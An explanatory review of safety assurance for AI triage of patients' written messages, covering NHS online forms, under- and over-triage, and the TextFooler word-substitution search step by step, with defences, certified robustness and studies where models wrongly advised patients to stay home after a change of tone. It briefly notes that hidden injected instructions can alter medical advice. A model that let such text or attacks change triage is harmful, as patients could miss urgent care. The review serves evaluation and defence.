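# Safety assurance for AI triage of clinical text: from fragile classifiers to patient risk and regulators' demands

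## Clinical text triage and the idea of a safety case

Clinical text triage is the sorting of patients by urgency or destination using written text, such as an online request to a doctor's practice, a nurse's note or a referral letter. Clinicians and reception staff have long done this work. Programs now do part of it by suggesting how soon somebody should see the patient or where the patient should go. Most of these programs are decision support, meaning they give a clinician or patient a suggestion but do not carry out the decision.

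People describe the same condition in different words, and some triage programs that score well on a standard test still change their answer when only the wording changes. Safety assurance is the work of showing with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Besides the test score, it therefore needs some account of how patients actually write and what happens to a patient after the program gives a wrong answer.

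### Where the text comes from

General practices in England received 9.5 million submissions through online forms in July 2026, 6.1 million of them clinical, according to *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, July 2026* (2026) from NHS England, which runs the country's National Health Service (NHS). Since October 2025, practices' contracts have required them to keep the forms open from 8am to 6.30pm. Patients have used the forms to report potentially serious symptoms, including chest pain, breathing difficulties and rectal bleeding, according to *GP online requests up by over one fifth in first month* (2025) in Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners (GPs).

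PATCHS, one of the commercial form systems, has an add-on that looks for such cases. It flags urgent and emergency requests to staff and gives the patient advice, for example to go to an emergency department. Without the add-on, PATCHS cannot pick out urgent requests, according to ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), the public register entry for a University of Manchester trial of it. NHS England is also adding its own triage tool to the NHS App, and NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* says every user should have it by April 2028. That tool adapts its questions to the patient's replies, then either directs the patient to a service (a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care) or passes the information to clinicians, who set the priority. There is little public information about how well it works. Pulse's *NHS England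 to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* reports that NHS England has not said how many patients used it in the pilot.

In an emergency department, a nurse usually writes the triage note. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, used notes from a Hong Kong hospital that record the complaint, the patient's condition on arrival, vital signs and relevant history. The output is one of five categories, with target times to treatment of 0, 10, 30, 120 or 180 minutes. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, instead gave language models the transcript of the nurse's conversation with the patient and asked for a single number.

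Triage is slower for referral letters. A GP writes to a specialist clinic, and someone there, often a senior doctor, decides how long the patient can wait. *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage* (Foley, Hession and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as typically manual and varied. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026) used five categories for letters to an Australian rheumatology clinic, from "within 1 day" to "within 12 months".

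In the United States, much of the text reaches primary care through patient portals and secure text lines. Medical assistants or care coordinators typically read these messages first, according to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, and practices in poorer areas are often short of such staff. Researchers have not agreed on what software should return for each message. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) uses four labels: self-care, schedule a visit, urgent clinician review, and emergency referral. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) defines six levels of urgency but has the model decide which of two patients is more urgent, which orders the inbox instead of labeling each message.

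Patients can also triage themselves by asking a chatbot. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with the NHS's online symptom checker for this purpose. The advice goes straight to the patient, and no member of staff has to see the exchange.

These settings differ in how much the program depends on the patient's wording. A triage nurse's note includes pulse, blood pressure and the nurse's trained view of what matters. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* notes that patients' messages often omit even the duration and severity of the symptom. The program may then have little besides the patient's wording to work with.

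### An invented message

The following request to a GP practice is made up, and it will serve as the running example.

> Hi, not sure if this is one for you. My chest has felt a bit tight since yesterday, mostly on the stairs, and it goes off when I sit down. Left arm's achy too but I was digging the garden at the weekend so probably that. I'm 58, on tablets for blood pressure. No rush, whenever someone's free.

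New chest tightness that comes with effort and goes away with rest, in a 58-year-old with high blood pressure, may mean that the heart muscle is short of blood, or it may come from the gardening. Nobody can tell which from the text, so a clinician needs to deal with the message the same day, and the patient needs an ambulance if the tightness comes on at rest and stays. The message's reference label, the answer that a test counts as correct, is therefore "urgent". One or more clinicians usually set reference labels, but this one is stipulated for the example. The message contains all the facts that make the case urgent, but its tone, the mention of the garden and the phrase "no rush" make it seem less urgent.

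### How the two families of system reach an answer

Developers train a purpose-built classifier on an archive of labelled texts. Software splits each text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns the tokens into numbers. Training then adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its outputs for the archived texts are close to their labels. For a new message, the classifier returns a score for each label in a fixed set, perhaps 0.31 for "urgent" and 0.69 for "routine". With these scores, the chest message is routine if the highest score decides, but urgent if the supplier has set a rule to flag anything above 0.30 for "urgent". Someone has to set this threshold, and in doing so decides which errors to accept.

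What a classifier can pick up depends on its design and, just as much, on its training texts. The simplest designs count words and ignore their order, so they treat "chest tight, not short of breath" and "short of breath, chest not tight" as the same input. BERT, a neural network design that many medical classifiers build on, represents each word in relation to all the others in the sentence. Training texts can be scarce or mostly unlabelled. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of software for referral triage. One study had only 208 letters, and another had 17,378 but labels for fewer than a tenth of them. Training texts can also be worded differently from the way patients describe their symptoms. The Shanghai system in *Evolution of the "Internet Plus Health Care" Mode Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* routes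 patients to 79 hospital departments and took its labels from medical records, which clinicians write. Its developers had to add recorded medical dialogues to connect clinical terms with the way patients talk. A classifier whose training texts all used the phrase "exertional chest tightness" might not recognise "a bit tight, mostly on the stairs" as the same symptom.

A general language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can be used for triage without an archive of labelled cases. Its developer has trained it on a very large body of text to predict the next token, and then to follow instructions. Whoever sets up the triage tool writes a prompt containing the task, the categories and sometimes a few worked examples ("few-shot" prompting), and adds the patient's text. The model generates a reply token by token, and the surrounding software extracts the category from it.

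In this family, the triage policy sits largely in the prompt. Roberts gave 23 models the same letters under two prompts. The longer one directed them to ignore pain severity and social impact, and to make patients wait as long as possible without risking death or organ damage. That rule is defensible for a clinic with a year-long queue but poor for a GP's inbox, and developers can change it by editing a few lines of text. Outputs can also vary by chance, because many models sample among likely next tokens. Lee and colleagues turned this sampling down to zero where they could, while Roberts ran every case three times and took the majority answer. Developers can also attach reference material. Wong and Wong had their system look up sections of the local triage guideline and similar patients among 3,000 past visits before it chose a category. A language model will usually give reasons that a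 clinician can check, though Wong and Wong warn that such models can produce plausible but unfounded reasoning.

The boundary between the families is blurring. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for an NHS evaluation, describes newer products that combine machine learning with hand-written clinical rules. Older tools such as NHS 111, the national urgent-care service, route patients by their answers to a fixed tree of questions, so a patient's phrasing matters much less.

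### Two kinds of error, and why accuracy hides one of them

Under-triage means giving a case a lower urgency than it needs, and over-triage means giving it a higher one. Roberts treats over-triage as the safer mistake, because under-triage exposes the patient to a potentially harmful delay. Shaw and colleagues say that NHS 111 may deliberately lean towards over-triage when information is limited. But Wong and Wong point out that over-triage in an emergency department takes staff and space from sicker people and adds to crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes.

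Accuracy, the share of cases given the right label, weights both kinds of error equally. The table uses 1,000 invented messages, 40 of them urgent, to show what accuracy can hide.

| | Model's label: urgent | Model's label: routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: urgent | 20 | 20 (under-triage) | 40 |
| Reference label: routine | 10 (over-triage) | 950 | 960 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

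The model labels 20 + 950 = 970 messages correctly, an accuracy of 97%, but it misses half of the urgent ones. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of urgent cases that the model labels urgent, here 20 of 40, or 50%. Precision is the share of urgent flags that are right, here 20 of 30. A program that labelled every message routine would reach 96% accuracy with a sensitivity of zero.

Urgent messages may be rarer in real inboxes than in the table. The Manchester trial expected at least 2,928 urgent and emergency requests in a year from 40 practices (ISRCTN), or about six per practice per month. In NHS England's July 2026 figures, an average practice received around a thousand clinical submissions. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from different years and the first is a minimum, but at six urgent messages in a thousand, a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.4% accurate.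 Even where urgent cases are common, a more accurate model can miss more of them. In the Korean emergency departments that Lee and colleagues studied, the most accurate model missed about a third of the urgent patients, while a slightly less accurate one missed about a tenth.

Both measures treat the reference label as correct, but clinicians disagree about urgency. In Roberts, all four rheumatologists chose the same category for only half of the letters. A second doctor would therefore have agreed with the model on some of the cases counted as errors, and the model and the reference label are both wrong on some of those counted as successes.

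### Changing the words

A perturbation is a change made to an input text to test whether the output changes. A meaning-preserving perturbation leaves the clinical facts and their urgency unchanged. In the chest message, misspelling "tight" as "tihgt" or moving the age to the first line would preserve the meaning. Writing "it doesn't go off when I sit down" would not, and a change in the model's output would then be appropriate, because tightness that persists at rest is a more worrying history.

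Anyone who reports that a model "failed" on altered text has to show that the right answer stayed the same, and it is easy to change that answer by accident. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested models on typing errors, homophones (words that sound alike, such as "heal" and "heel") and missing words. In one worked example, a question about a patient's "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the eyes, loses the word "icterus". The deletion removes the symptom itself, so a changed answer no longer counts against the model as it would after a spelling mistake.

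Robustness is how well a model keeps giving the right answer when inputs vary in ways that should not matter. Joshi defines it as performance that stays both consistent and accurate. Accuracy is necessary because a model that labelled twenty versions of the chest message "routine" would be consistent but wrong.

An adversarial example is an input altered by a deliberate search until the model gives a wrong answer. Usually a program runs the search. It swaps a word for a near-synonym, checks the model's output, keeps the swap if it helped, and tries again. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct classifications that the search turns into errors. In the table the model starts with 970 correct labels, so a search that overturned 194 of them would have a success rate of 20%. The 30 messages the model got wrong from the start are not counted. A 20%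 rate does not mean that one in five patients will get a wrong label, because the rate depends on how many rewordings the search tries, and patients do not search for wording that makes the model fail.

### Who changes the words, and why

Most variation comes from people who are trying to be understood. They may be tired or ill, typing on a phone, writing in a second language or playing down their symptoms. Joshi cites research in which roughly 14% of health searches contained typing errors. No one is trying to cause a wrong answer, so the resulting errors can fall in either direction. But this kind of variation is present in every message, every day, so a small weakness can affect a great many patients.

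A patient who wants to be seen sooner, and has learned that "crushing chest pain" gets a call back within the hour, may write that about a sore rib. The urgent label is correct for that description, but the description is false, so making the classifier robust to wording would not prevent the problem. People further down the queue then wait longer. Patients may also understate their symptoms. Someone who knows that an honest answer will bring advice to go to the emergency department might do this to keep the chance of a GP appointment, and the system would then under-triage a patient who is really ill.

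To harm a particular patient, an attacker would have to alter that patient's text before it reaches the model, or plant text that a language model will treat as an instruction, for instance in an attached letter. Health services do have to defend against intruders, but probably few people have both the access and the motive to reword a stranger's description of their symptoms.

Joshi complains that work on robustness is sometimes reduced to attempts to exploit a system, while the mistakes of everyday users get less attention. Adversarial search is also relevant to those mistakes, because it can prove that a damaging rewording exists. If an ordinary patient might plausibly have typed that rewording, the finding matters even without an attacker. How often patients type such things has to be measured separately.

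### From an error to an argument about safety

Suppose the chest message arrives at six on a Friday evening and the model labels it routine. This is a hazard, a situation that could lead to patient harm. Harm may not follow, because the tightness may be a strained muscle, or the patient may call an ambulance on Saturday without waiting for the practice. Clinical risk combines the likelihood of harm to a patient with its severity, so a hazard that seldom leads to harm can still carry a high risk if the harm is a heart attack at home.

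There may be safeguards between the wrong label and the heart attack. A safeguard is anything outside the model that can catch its error before it causes harm, such as a receptionist who skims the routine queue before closing, or an automatic reply on when to call an ambulance. Shaw and colleagues report that final decisions in the NHS currently remain subject to human review, but a review on Monday morning may come too late for this patient. They also describe triage as spread across software, staff and office routines, with no single moment of decision.

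A clinical safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Suppliers of health software in England have to write one. The argument rests on a hazard log, which records each hazard, its causes, its safeguards and the remaining risk. For the Friday message, the log might give the hazard as "urgent request labelled routine", with casual wording as one cause and the receptionist's evening check as one safeguard. The supplier then has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The evidence would include tests of the model on reworded messages and, for the receptionist's check, records of when staff actually opened the routine queue.

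The phrase "stated use in a stated setting" matters because the same model with the same 50% sensitivity might be tolerable in a practice where a nurse reads every message within the hour and the flag only moves some of them up, but intolerable where routine messages wait until Monday. How the tool compares with having no software also depends on the staff. PATCHS without its add-on leaves urgent requests unmarked among the rest, so a missed flag puts the chest message no further back than it would have been anyway, as long as staff keep reading unflagged messages as carefully as before. If they start to feel reassured when a message has no flag, the patient waits longer than if the practice had never bought the tool.

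## Experiments that search for wording that makes the classifier fail

A supplier can test a triage classifier on reworded messages written by people, or it can have a program try hundreds of rewordings per message and keep any that make the classifier fail. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a widely used program of this kind. TextFooler needs only the label and scores that the classifier returns for each text, not its internal weights, so a hospital could run it on any product it has bought that returns scores.

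### How a word-substitution search works

To illustrate the steps with invented scores, suppose a classifier gives the chest message 0.72 for "urgent" and 0.28 for "routine", and chooses the label with the higher score. Its initial label, "urgent", is correct.

TextFooler begins by ranking the words by influence. It deletes each of the message's 58 words in turn, runs the classifier on what is left and records how far the score for the right label drops:

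> influence of a word = score for the right label with the whole text − score for the right label without that word

If the score falls from 0.72 to 0.55 without "tight" and to 0.58 without "chest", their influences are 0.17 and 0.14. When deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the wrong label's score to that word's influence. It does not replace very common words such as "the", "when" and "none", which preserves the grammar and, in clinical text, some negations.

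The program then looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms for the most influential word. It finds them with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, and accepts only words with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means that two vectors point the same way). It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word. It then puts each remaining candidate into the message, uses a separate model to turn the old and new messages into sentence vectors, and discards the candidate if those vectors are too far apart.

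The classifier then scores the remaining messages. If any of them changes the label, TextFooler keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement word that lowered the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. Here, replacing "tight" with "stiff" might lower the score to 0.57, and then replacing "chest" with "torso" might lower it to 0.46, changing the label to "routine". The symptom now reads "My torso has felt a bit stiff since yesterday". TextFooler counts this as a success, though a clinician might disagree because a stiff torso after a weekend of digging sounds more like a pulled muscle.

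Jin and colleagues ran the search against BERT as it classified film reviews of about 20 words as positive or negative. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. The search changed about one word in six and ran the classifier 166 times per review on average. When the same share of words was changed at random positions, BERT's accuracy was still 68.3%, so most of the drop came from targeting the influential words. A patient's odd choice of word is probably closer to the random case than to the targeted one.

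### Two ways to count the damage

The attack success rate and the accuracy under attack divide by different totals:

> attack success rate = texts right before the search and wrong after it ÷ texts right before the search
>
> accuracy under attack = texts still right after the search ÷ all texts tested

Accuracy under attack therefore equals accuracy before the attack × (1 − attack success rate). In the earlier example, the attack overturned 194 of 970 correct labels, a success rate of 20%. That left 776 of the 1,000 messages correctly labelled, an accuracy under attack of 77.6%. Some researchers compute "accuracy under attack" only on texts that the classifier got right at first. A poor classifier can then look very robust, because its original mistakes are not counted.

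### Attacks on clinical classifiers

The early clinical experiments used cruder edits than TextFooler's. In *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2023) tested a neural network that sorts pathology reports by type of cancer, adding the name of a cancer site to the end of every report. The network's score (micro F1, which equals accuracy when each document has exactly one label) was 0.96 on the unaltered reports. Adding the word "breast" once lowered it to 0.80, and adding it three times lowered it to 0.23. Adding "sarcoma" three times lowered it only to 0.76. The added words did not change the correct classifications, so the network was evidently relying on single keywords. General language models are also vulnerable to added text. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* found that instructions hidden from the user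 can change a model's medical recommendations, although one of the paper's reviewers doubted that this counts as an adversarial attack.

In *Exploiting vulnerabilities of machine learning models in medical text* (Kinetik, 2025), Maulana, Basuki and Wardhana ran TextFooler on descriptions of lung disease. Their dataset has 80,000 short first-person texts, 10,000 for each of eight classes. One class is "normal" and the others are groups of diseases or X-ray findings, such as "obstructive pulmonary diseases", "encapsulated lesions" and "higher density". None of the classes is a level of urgency, so a flipped label changes the diagnosis but does not necessarily mean under-triage.

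The experiments tested three classifiers. MedBERT is a version of BERT whose developers trained it on medical text. The random forest, in which many decision trees vote, was the best of five traditional methods. The stacked ensemble feeds the predictions of three traditional models into a final model that makes the decision. The search ran on 1,000 texts for each classifier, once with the original TextFooler and once with a variant in which a BERT model proposes the replacement words.

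| | MedBERT | Random forest | Stacked ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 99.97% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Accuracy after TextFooler | 14.6% | 72.3% | 94.6% |
| Success rate of TextFooler, results table | 85.40% | 27.63% | 5.31% |
| Success rate of TextFooler, abstract | 76.8% | 28.73% | 5.21% |
| Accuracy after the variant | 64.7% | 82.2% | 95.9% |
| Success rate of the variant | 35.53% | 17.72% | 4.00% |

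The abstract and the results table disagree, by almost nine points for MedBERT, and Maulana and colleagues do not explain why. The results table is the better guide because its rows fit together. If the random forest got 999 of the 1,000 texts right before the search and 723 after it, the success rate is 276 ÷ 999, or 27.63%, exactly the printed figure. (One cell is slightly off. With 647 texts still right, the variant's success rate against MedBERT cannot be above 35.3%.)

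After some word swaps, a medical classifier with a nearly perfect test score gets six texts in seven wrong, but the test score deserves as much suspicion as the classifier. The texts are full of random words that no patient would write, such as "popeyed skin" and a lung that is "anticeremonial healthy", and many sentences have words missing. Somebody seems to have produced a large dataset from a smaller one by inserting and deleting words at random. The texts that the models got wrong also suggest this. All four that Maulana and colleagues print repeat "i can't breathe" with different odd words mixed in, and two are labelled "chest changes" while the other two are labelled "encapsulated lesions".

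If near-copies of one original sit in both the training and the test texts, a classifier can score almost perfectly just by matching copies. That would explain why even the very simple naive Bayes method reached 99.97% accuracy with one set of word vectors, though it managed only 57.72% with another. Maulana and colleagues themselves call the near-perfect accuracy unrealistic. They name data leakage and overfitting as possible causes, say they took precautions against both, and leave the question to future work. A classifier that matches copies may well be easy to break by swapping the words it matches on, so the fall to 14.6% is weak evidence about how a classifier trained on real patients' messages would behave.

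Some of the swaps also changed the clinical meaning of the text. In the one successful attack that the study prints, the patient originally coughs up "mucus", and the label is "obstructive pulmonary diseases". TextFooler replaced "mucus" with "pus" and made about eight other changes ("feel very tired" became "smell much weary"), and the label changed to "degenerative infectious diseases". Pus is a sign of infection, so a doctor who read only the altered text might well agree with the new label. If so, the experiment counted a correct response as a failure. Maulana and colleagues report no check of the altered texts by clinicians, so nobody knows how many of the 854 successes against MedBERT are of this kind.

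The good results are also open to doubt. TextFooler chooses its changes by looking for small drops in the classifier's score, but a random forest's score depends on how many trees switch their vote, so it may not move at all when one word changes. The search then has no guidance. Consistent with this, TextFooler returned the text unchanged in some of the study's failed attacks. A low success rate can mean either that no damaging rewording exists or that TextFooler could not find one. Running the ensemble on the rewordings that fooled MedBERT would have been a simple way to tell the difference, since such texts sometimes fool other models too. In Jin and colleagues' sentence-pair task, texts built to fool BERT lowered two other models' accuracy to 58% and 55%, though on long film reviews, texts built the same way left other models at about 85%.

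### Why a high similarity score does not mean the same illness

TextFooler has filters that are supposed to prevent a swap like mucus for pus. They fail because their scores rely on word vectors, which reflect the contexts in which words appear. "Mucus" and "pus" both appear near "cough", "thick" and "green", so a general-purpose synonym finder rates them as similar, even though the difference helps a doctor tell one group of diseases from another.

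The sentence score has a different weakness because it mostly tracks how many words changed. Jin and colleagues found that the share of altered words accounted for 94% of the variation in average similarity across their classification experiments. A long text with one altered word will therefore nearly always pass. Changing "58" to "18" in the chest message leaves 57 of its 58 words the same but makes the patient a teenager, for whom a heart attack is far less likely.

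Even outside medicine, the filters let through many changes that may not preserve the meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether TextFooler's changes had preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, roughly "not sure". Jin and colleagues' judges had given much more favourable ratings, but they were asked whether the two sentences were similar, and sentences that differ by a word or two can look similar while meaning different things. Morris and colleagues then raised the required similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, the level at which people on average agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. Across five datasets, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

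The successful attacks on MedBERT had an average similarity of 70.6%, well below 0.98, though the two scales may not match exactly.

Later work largely agreed. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification (2021)*, crowd workers judged 100 word swaps from each of several attacks and tended to disagree that the new word kept the meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks? (2022)* traced part of the problem to words with several senses, because a thesaurus lists synonyms for every sense. These judgements required no medical knowledge. A threshold that works for film reviews could still allow swaps that only a clinician would recognise as wrong, so someone with clinical training has to read the rewordings, as physicians have done in other kinds of experiments.

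### Defences

The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which the developer runs the search on the training texts, adds each rewording that makes the classifier fail to the archive under the original's label, and trains the classifier again. Early results were poor. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under attack on film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%, and Morris and colleagues, who repeated the exercise over five runs, found no significant gain. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger gain, from 12% to 48%, but against a narrower attack that places short trigger phrases in front of a film review.

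Newer methods generate the altered inputs during training and work much better. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) compared several defences on film reviews. An adversarial training method called ATFL raised one network's accuracy under a synonym attack from 0.6% with ordinary training to 63.6%, but training was slower and accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89.7% to 85.0%. Clinical text adds a further problem that these tests would not detect. If the search swaps "mucus" for "pus" and the developer keeps the old label, the classifier learns to ignore the presence of pus.

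Masking removes words that the classifier should not rely on. Fatehi and colleagues removed the names of cancer types from the pathology reports. Their attacks then had no effect, and performance without an attack fell only from 0.962 to 0.954. But they removed words they already knew to be dangerous, and masking them gives no protection against other words.

In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) tried a more general approach. Their classifier labels biomedical articles, not clinical text, by the kind of study, such as a randomised trial or a case report. In half of the training articles, they masked the names of diseases, drugs, body parts and the like, replacing each with a marker for the type of thing named. They also trained the network to be bad at guessing an article's topic, so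 that it would have to use other words to identify the study design. The attack success rate fell from 25.4% to 19.9%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy, while training time rose from 11.25 to 19.8 hours. Masking alone lowered the success rate to 20.6%, so it accounted for most of the reduction.

That "success rate" is not comparable with TextFooler's because it comes from a fixed set of replacements and random deletions, with no search for the worst wording. The method would also have to mask different words for triage. Disease names distract from an article's study design, but a triage classifier should read words such as "chest" and "blood pressure". A supplier would want to mask "no rush" and the mention of the garden, although even the garden is a clue to a strained muscle.

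The third option is to combine several models in an ensemble, because a rewording that fools one model may not fool the others. The stacked ensemble in the lung-disease study lost about five points of accuracy under attack and none on the original texts. This is the best result in that study, but it is hard to rely on because of the texts used and because the search may have missed rewordings that would fool the ensemble. Running several models also takes more computation than running one.

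### Certified robustness

All of these defences can fail against a search that nobody has tried yet. Certified robustness aims instead to prove mathematically that no change within a stated set can alter the label of a given text. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP (2025)* defines that set as every combination of listed synonyms, which is far too many to test one by one for a 58-word message.

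One approach is to limit how sharply the classifier's output can change. When a synonym replaces a word, the word's vector moves a short distance. Bouri and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the slope of the output (how fast it changes as the vectors move) and on its curvature (how fast the slope changes), and they penalise large values of both during training. In one dimension, their bound comes down to:

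> change in output ≤ steepest slope × distance moved + ½ × greatest curvature × distance moved²

The bound applies to each label's score separately, and the top label's score can fall while the runner-up's rises. The label therefore cannot flip if the bounds for those two scores add up to less than the gap between them. On film reviews, one of their networks kept 86.1% accuracy under an attack that reduced an ordinarily trained network to 0.2%, and it lost less than a point of accuracy on unaltered text. On sorting questions by topic, another network's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 72.6% to 63.3%, while its accuracy under attack was 90.7%. That second figure counts only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack, so the network was right under attack on 0.633 × 0.907, or about 57%, of all texts. If the figures for the best earlier method use the same count, the same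 calculation gives it 49%, and the reported lead of 23.4 points shrinks to about eight. The accuracies under attack come from running three particular searches, so they are weaker evidence than the proof that "certified" suggests.

The other approach is randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier, including a large language model that the tester can only query. The software makes many copies of the message, blanks out different random words in each, runs the classifier on every copy and takes the majority label. A changed word can affect only the copies in which it is still visible. Suppose each copy of the chest message keeps 11 of the 58 words. If somebody changes d words, the share of copies affected is at most

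> 1 − C(58 − d, 11) ÷ C(58, 11)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. That is 19% for one changed word, 35% for two and 47% for three. If 90% of the copies vote "urgent", two changes could at worst bring the vote down to 55%, which is still a majority. Three could bring it to 43%. The certificate for this message therefore covers any two replacements (leaving aside a small allowance for having tested only a sample of the possible copies).

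*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts this for large language models. It fills the blanks with synonyms so that the copies stay readable, and discards copies whose meaning has drifted from the rest. To reduce computation, it first has a language model cut the text down to its most important words. The certificate then applies only to the shortened text, which is a problem for triage because the shortening could remove a detail like "mostly on the stairs".

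*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words instead of blanking them, and deletes a larger share from longer texts. Its certificates cover insertions and deletions as well as replacements. Ordinary accuracy was within two points of earlier certified methods. The method runs the model 1,000 times to label a text and another 4,000 times to certify it. An English general practice with about a thousand clinical submissions a month would therefore need five million runs each month.

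The guarantee may come to need less computation, but it has a deeper problem for medicine because it limits how many words change, not how much the meaning changes. For example, a classifier might label a message that starts "My thumb has felt a bit tight since yesterday" as "routine", with a certificate that covers any one-word replacement. If "chest" replaces "thumb", the certificate still holds, so the classifier is guaranteed to label chest tightness "routine". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a stand-in for meaning. That may be tolerable for film reviews, where one word seldom turns praise into scorn, but in triage one word often determines how urgent a case is. Certificates based on synonym lists avoid this problem only if the lists are medically sound. Bouri and colleagues take theirs from the nearest neighbours in general-purpose word vectors, where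 "mucus" and "pus" may well be close together.

### What an assessor can learn from a search

A single example from a search can prove that the classifier has a fault. It is enough for TextFooler to find a version of the chest message that the classifier labels "routine" and for a clinician to confirm that this version still describes an urgent case. The supplier can then record the example in the hazard log, fix what it can, and run the same message again after every update.

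A search that finds no wording that makes the classifier fail proves much less than one that does. TextFooler changes one word at a time and never revises an earlier change, so it can miss combinations that would work. Morris and colleagues compared it with a genetic search, which recombines many altered versions of a text, under the same limits on changes in meaning. The genetic search succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6% under the strict limits) but needed more than a hundred times as many runs of the classifier. A search's success rate is therefore a lower bound on how often the classifier can be made to fail, provided the altered texts kept their meaning. An assessor comparing two suppliers needs to use the same texts, search and limits for both. Changing only the source of the replacement words cut the success rate against MedBERT from 85% to about 35%.

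A single overall rate can also hide the errors that matter most. TextFooler normally stops at any wrong label, so a sore throat mislabelled "urgent" counts the same as a heart attack mislabelled "routine". In the example of 1,000 messages, only 20 of the 970 correctly labelled messages were urgent, and a search that changed 194 labels could have changed all 20 of those or none. For triage, it makes more sense to start only from urgent messages and to stop only when the label becomes less urgent.

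These experiments are harder to run on general language models. Many return only text, without scores to guide the search, and their answers can vary from one run to the next. A tester has to run the unaltered message several times first, or a random change in the answer will look like a successful attack. The clinical results above come from older, purpose-built classifiers and give little indication of how a current general model would perform.

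These searches cannot measure how often patients write the words that make the classifier fail. A 5% success rate with words patients use every day could be more worrying than an 85% rate that depends entirely on phrases like "smell much weary".

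## Experiments that reword a case and compare models with physicians

A word-substitution search finds wording that makes a classifier fail, even if no patient would write it. Other experiments use differences found in patients' real writing. Researchers rewrite a case with more emotion, hedging or typing errors, or with a different patient gender, and check whether the model's recommendation changes. Some also give the rewritten case to physicians, because if their recommendations change too, the rewrite may have altered the case's clinical meaning.

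### The design

The chest message could be reworded in a colourful tone ("Oh wow, my chest has felt really tight since yesterday") or with added hedging ("I think my chest has maybe felt a bit tight"). The researcher asks the model the same question about each version and counts how often the answer differs from the one it gave for the original. Language models' answers also vary from run to run, so a careful researcher repeats the original text and subtracts this background variation.

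Three related studies, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, use this design: *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) and *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). All three ask the same yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should come to a clinic, urgent care or an emergency department, and whether they need a test, a referral or another medical resource. All three also use summaries of invented cancer patients, each with a message from the patient, and posts from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer health questions.

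| | *The Medium is the Message* | *MedPerturb* | *Sense and Sensitivity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cases | 61 cancer, 147 Reddit; 1,333 exam-style cases for diagnosis | 50 cancer, 50 Reddit, 100 exam-style | 100 cancer, 195 Reddit, 1,659 exam-style or structured |
| What changes | Gender, tone, hedging, exclamation marks, typing errors, spacing, capitals | Gender, tone, hedging, format | Gender, tone, hedging |
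| Models | GPT-4, Llama-3 (two sizes), Palmyra-Med | GPT-4, Llama-3 (two sizes), Palmyra-Med | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B |
| People who read the rewrites | None | 36 medical students | 10 physicians |

### Typing errors, spacing and tone

In *The Medium is the Message*, the models wrote a free-text reply to each patient, and a small language model reduced it to three yes-or-no answers. After subtracting background variation, Gourabathina and colleagues found that each of the nine rewrites changed the self-management answer in a further 5 to 13% of cases. Colourful tone had the largest effect (12.9 points), followed by hedging (9.8). Typing errors added 7.0 points, and extra spaces 6.4. Answers about visits changed less, by 0.9 to 5.4 points.

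Many of the changes withheld care from patients who needed it. Colourful tone led to wrong advice to stay at home in a further 5.9% of the cases with clinicians' labels, and wrongly removed a recommended visit in 3.6%. For typing errors the figures were 1.8% and 1.1%, though the 1.1% could be due to chance. Overall accuracy did not change, so corrections elsewhere must have offset the new errors, which a supplier measuring only accuracy would have missed.

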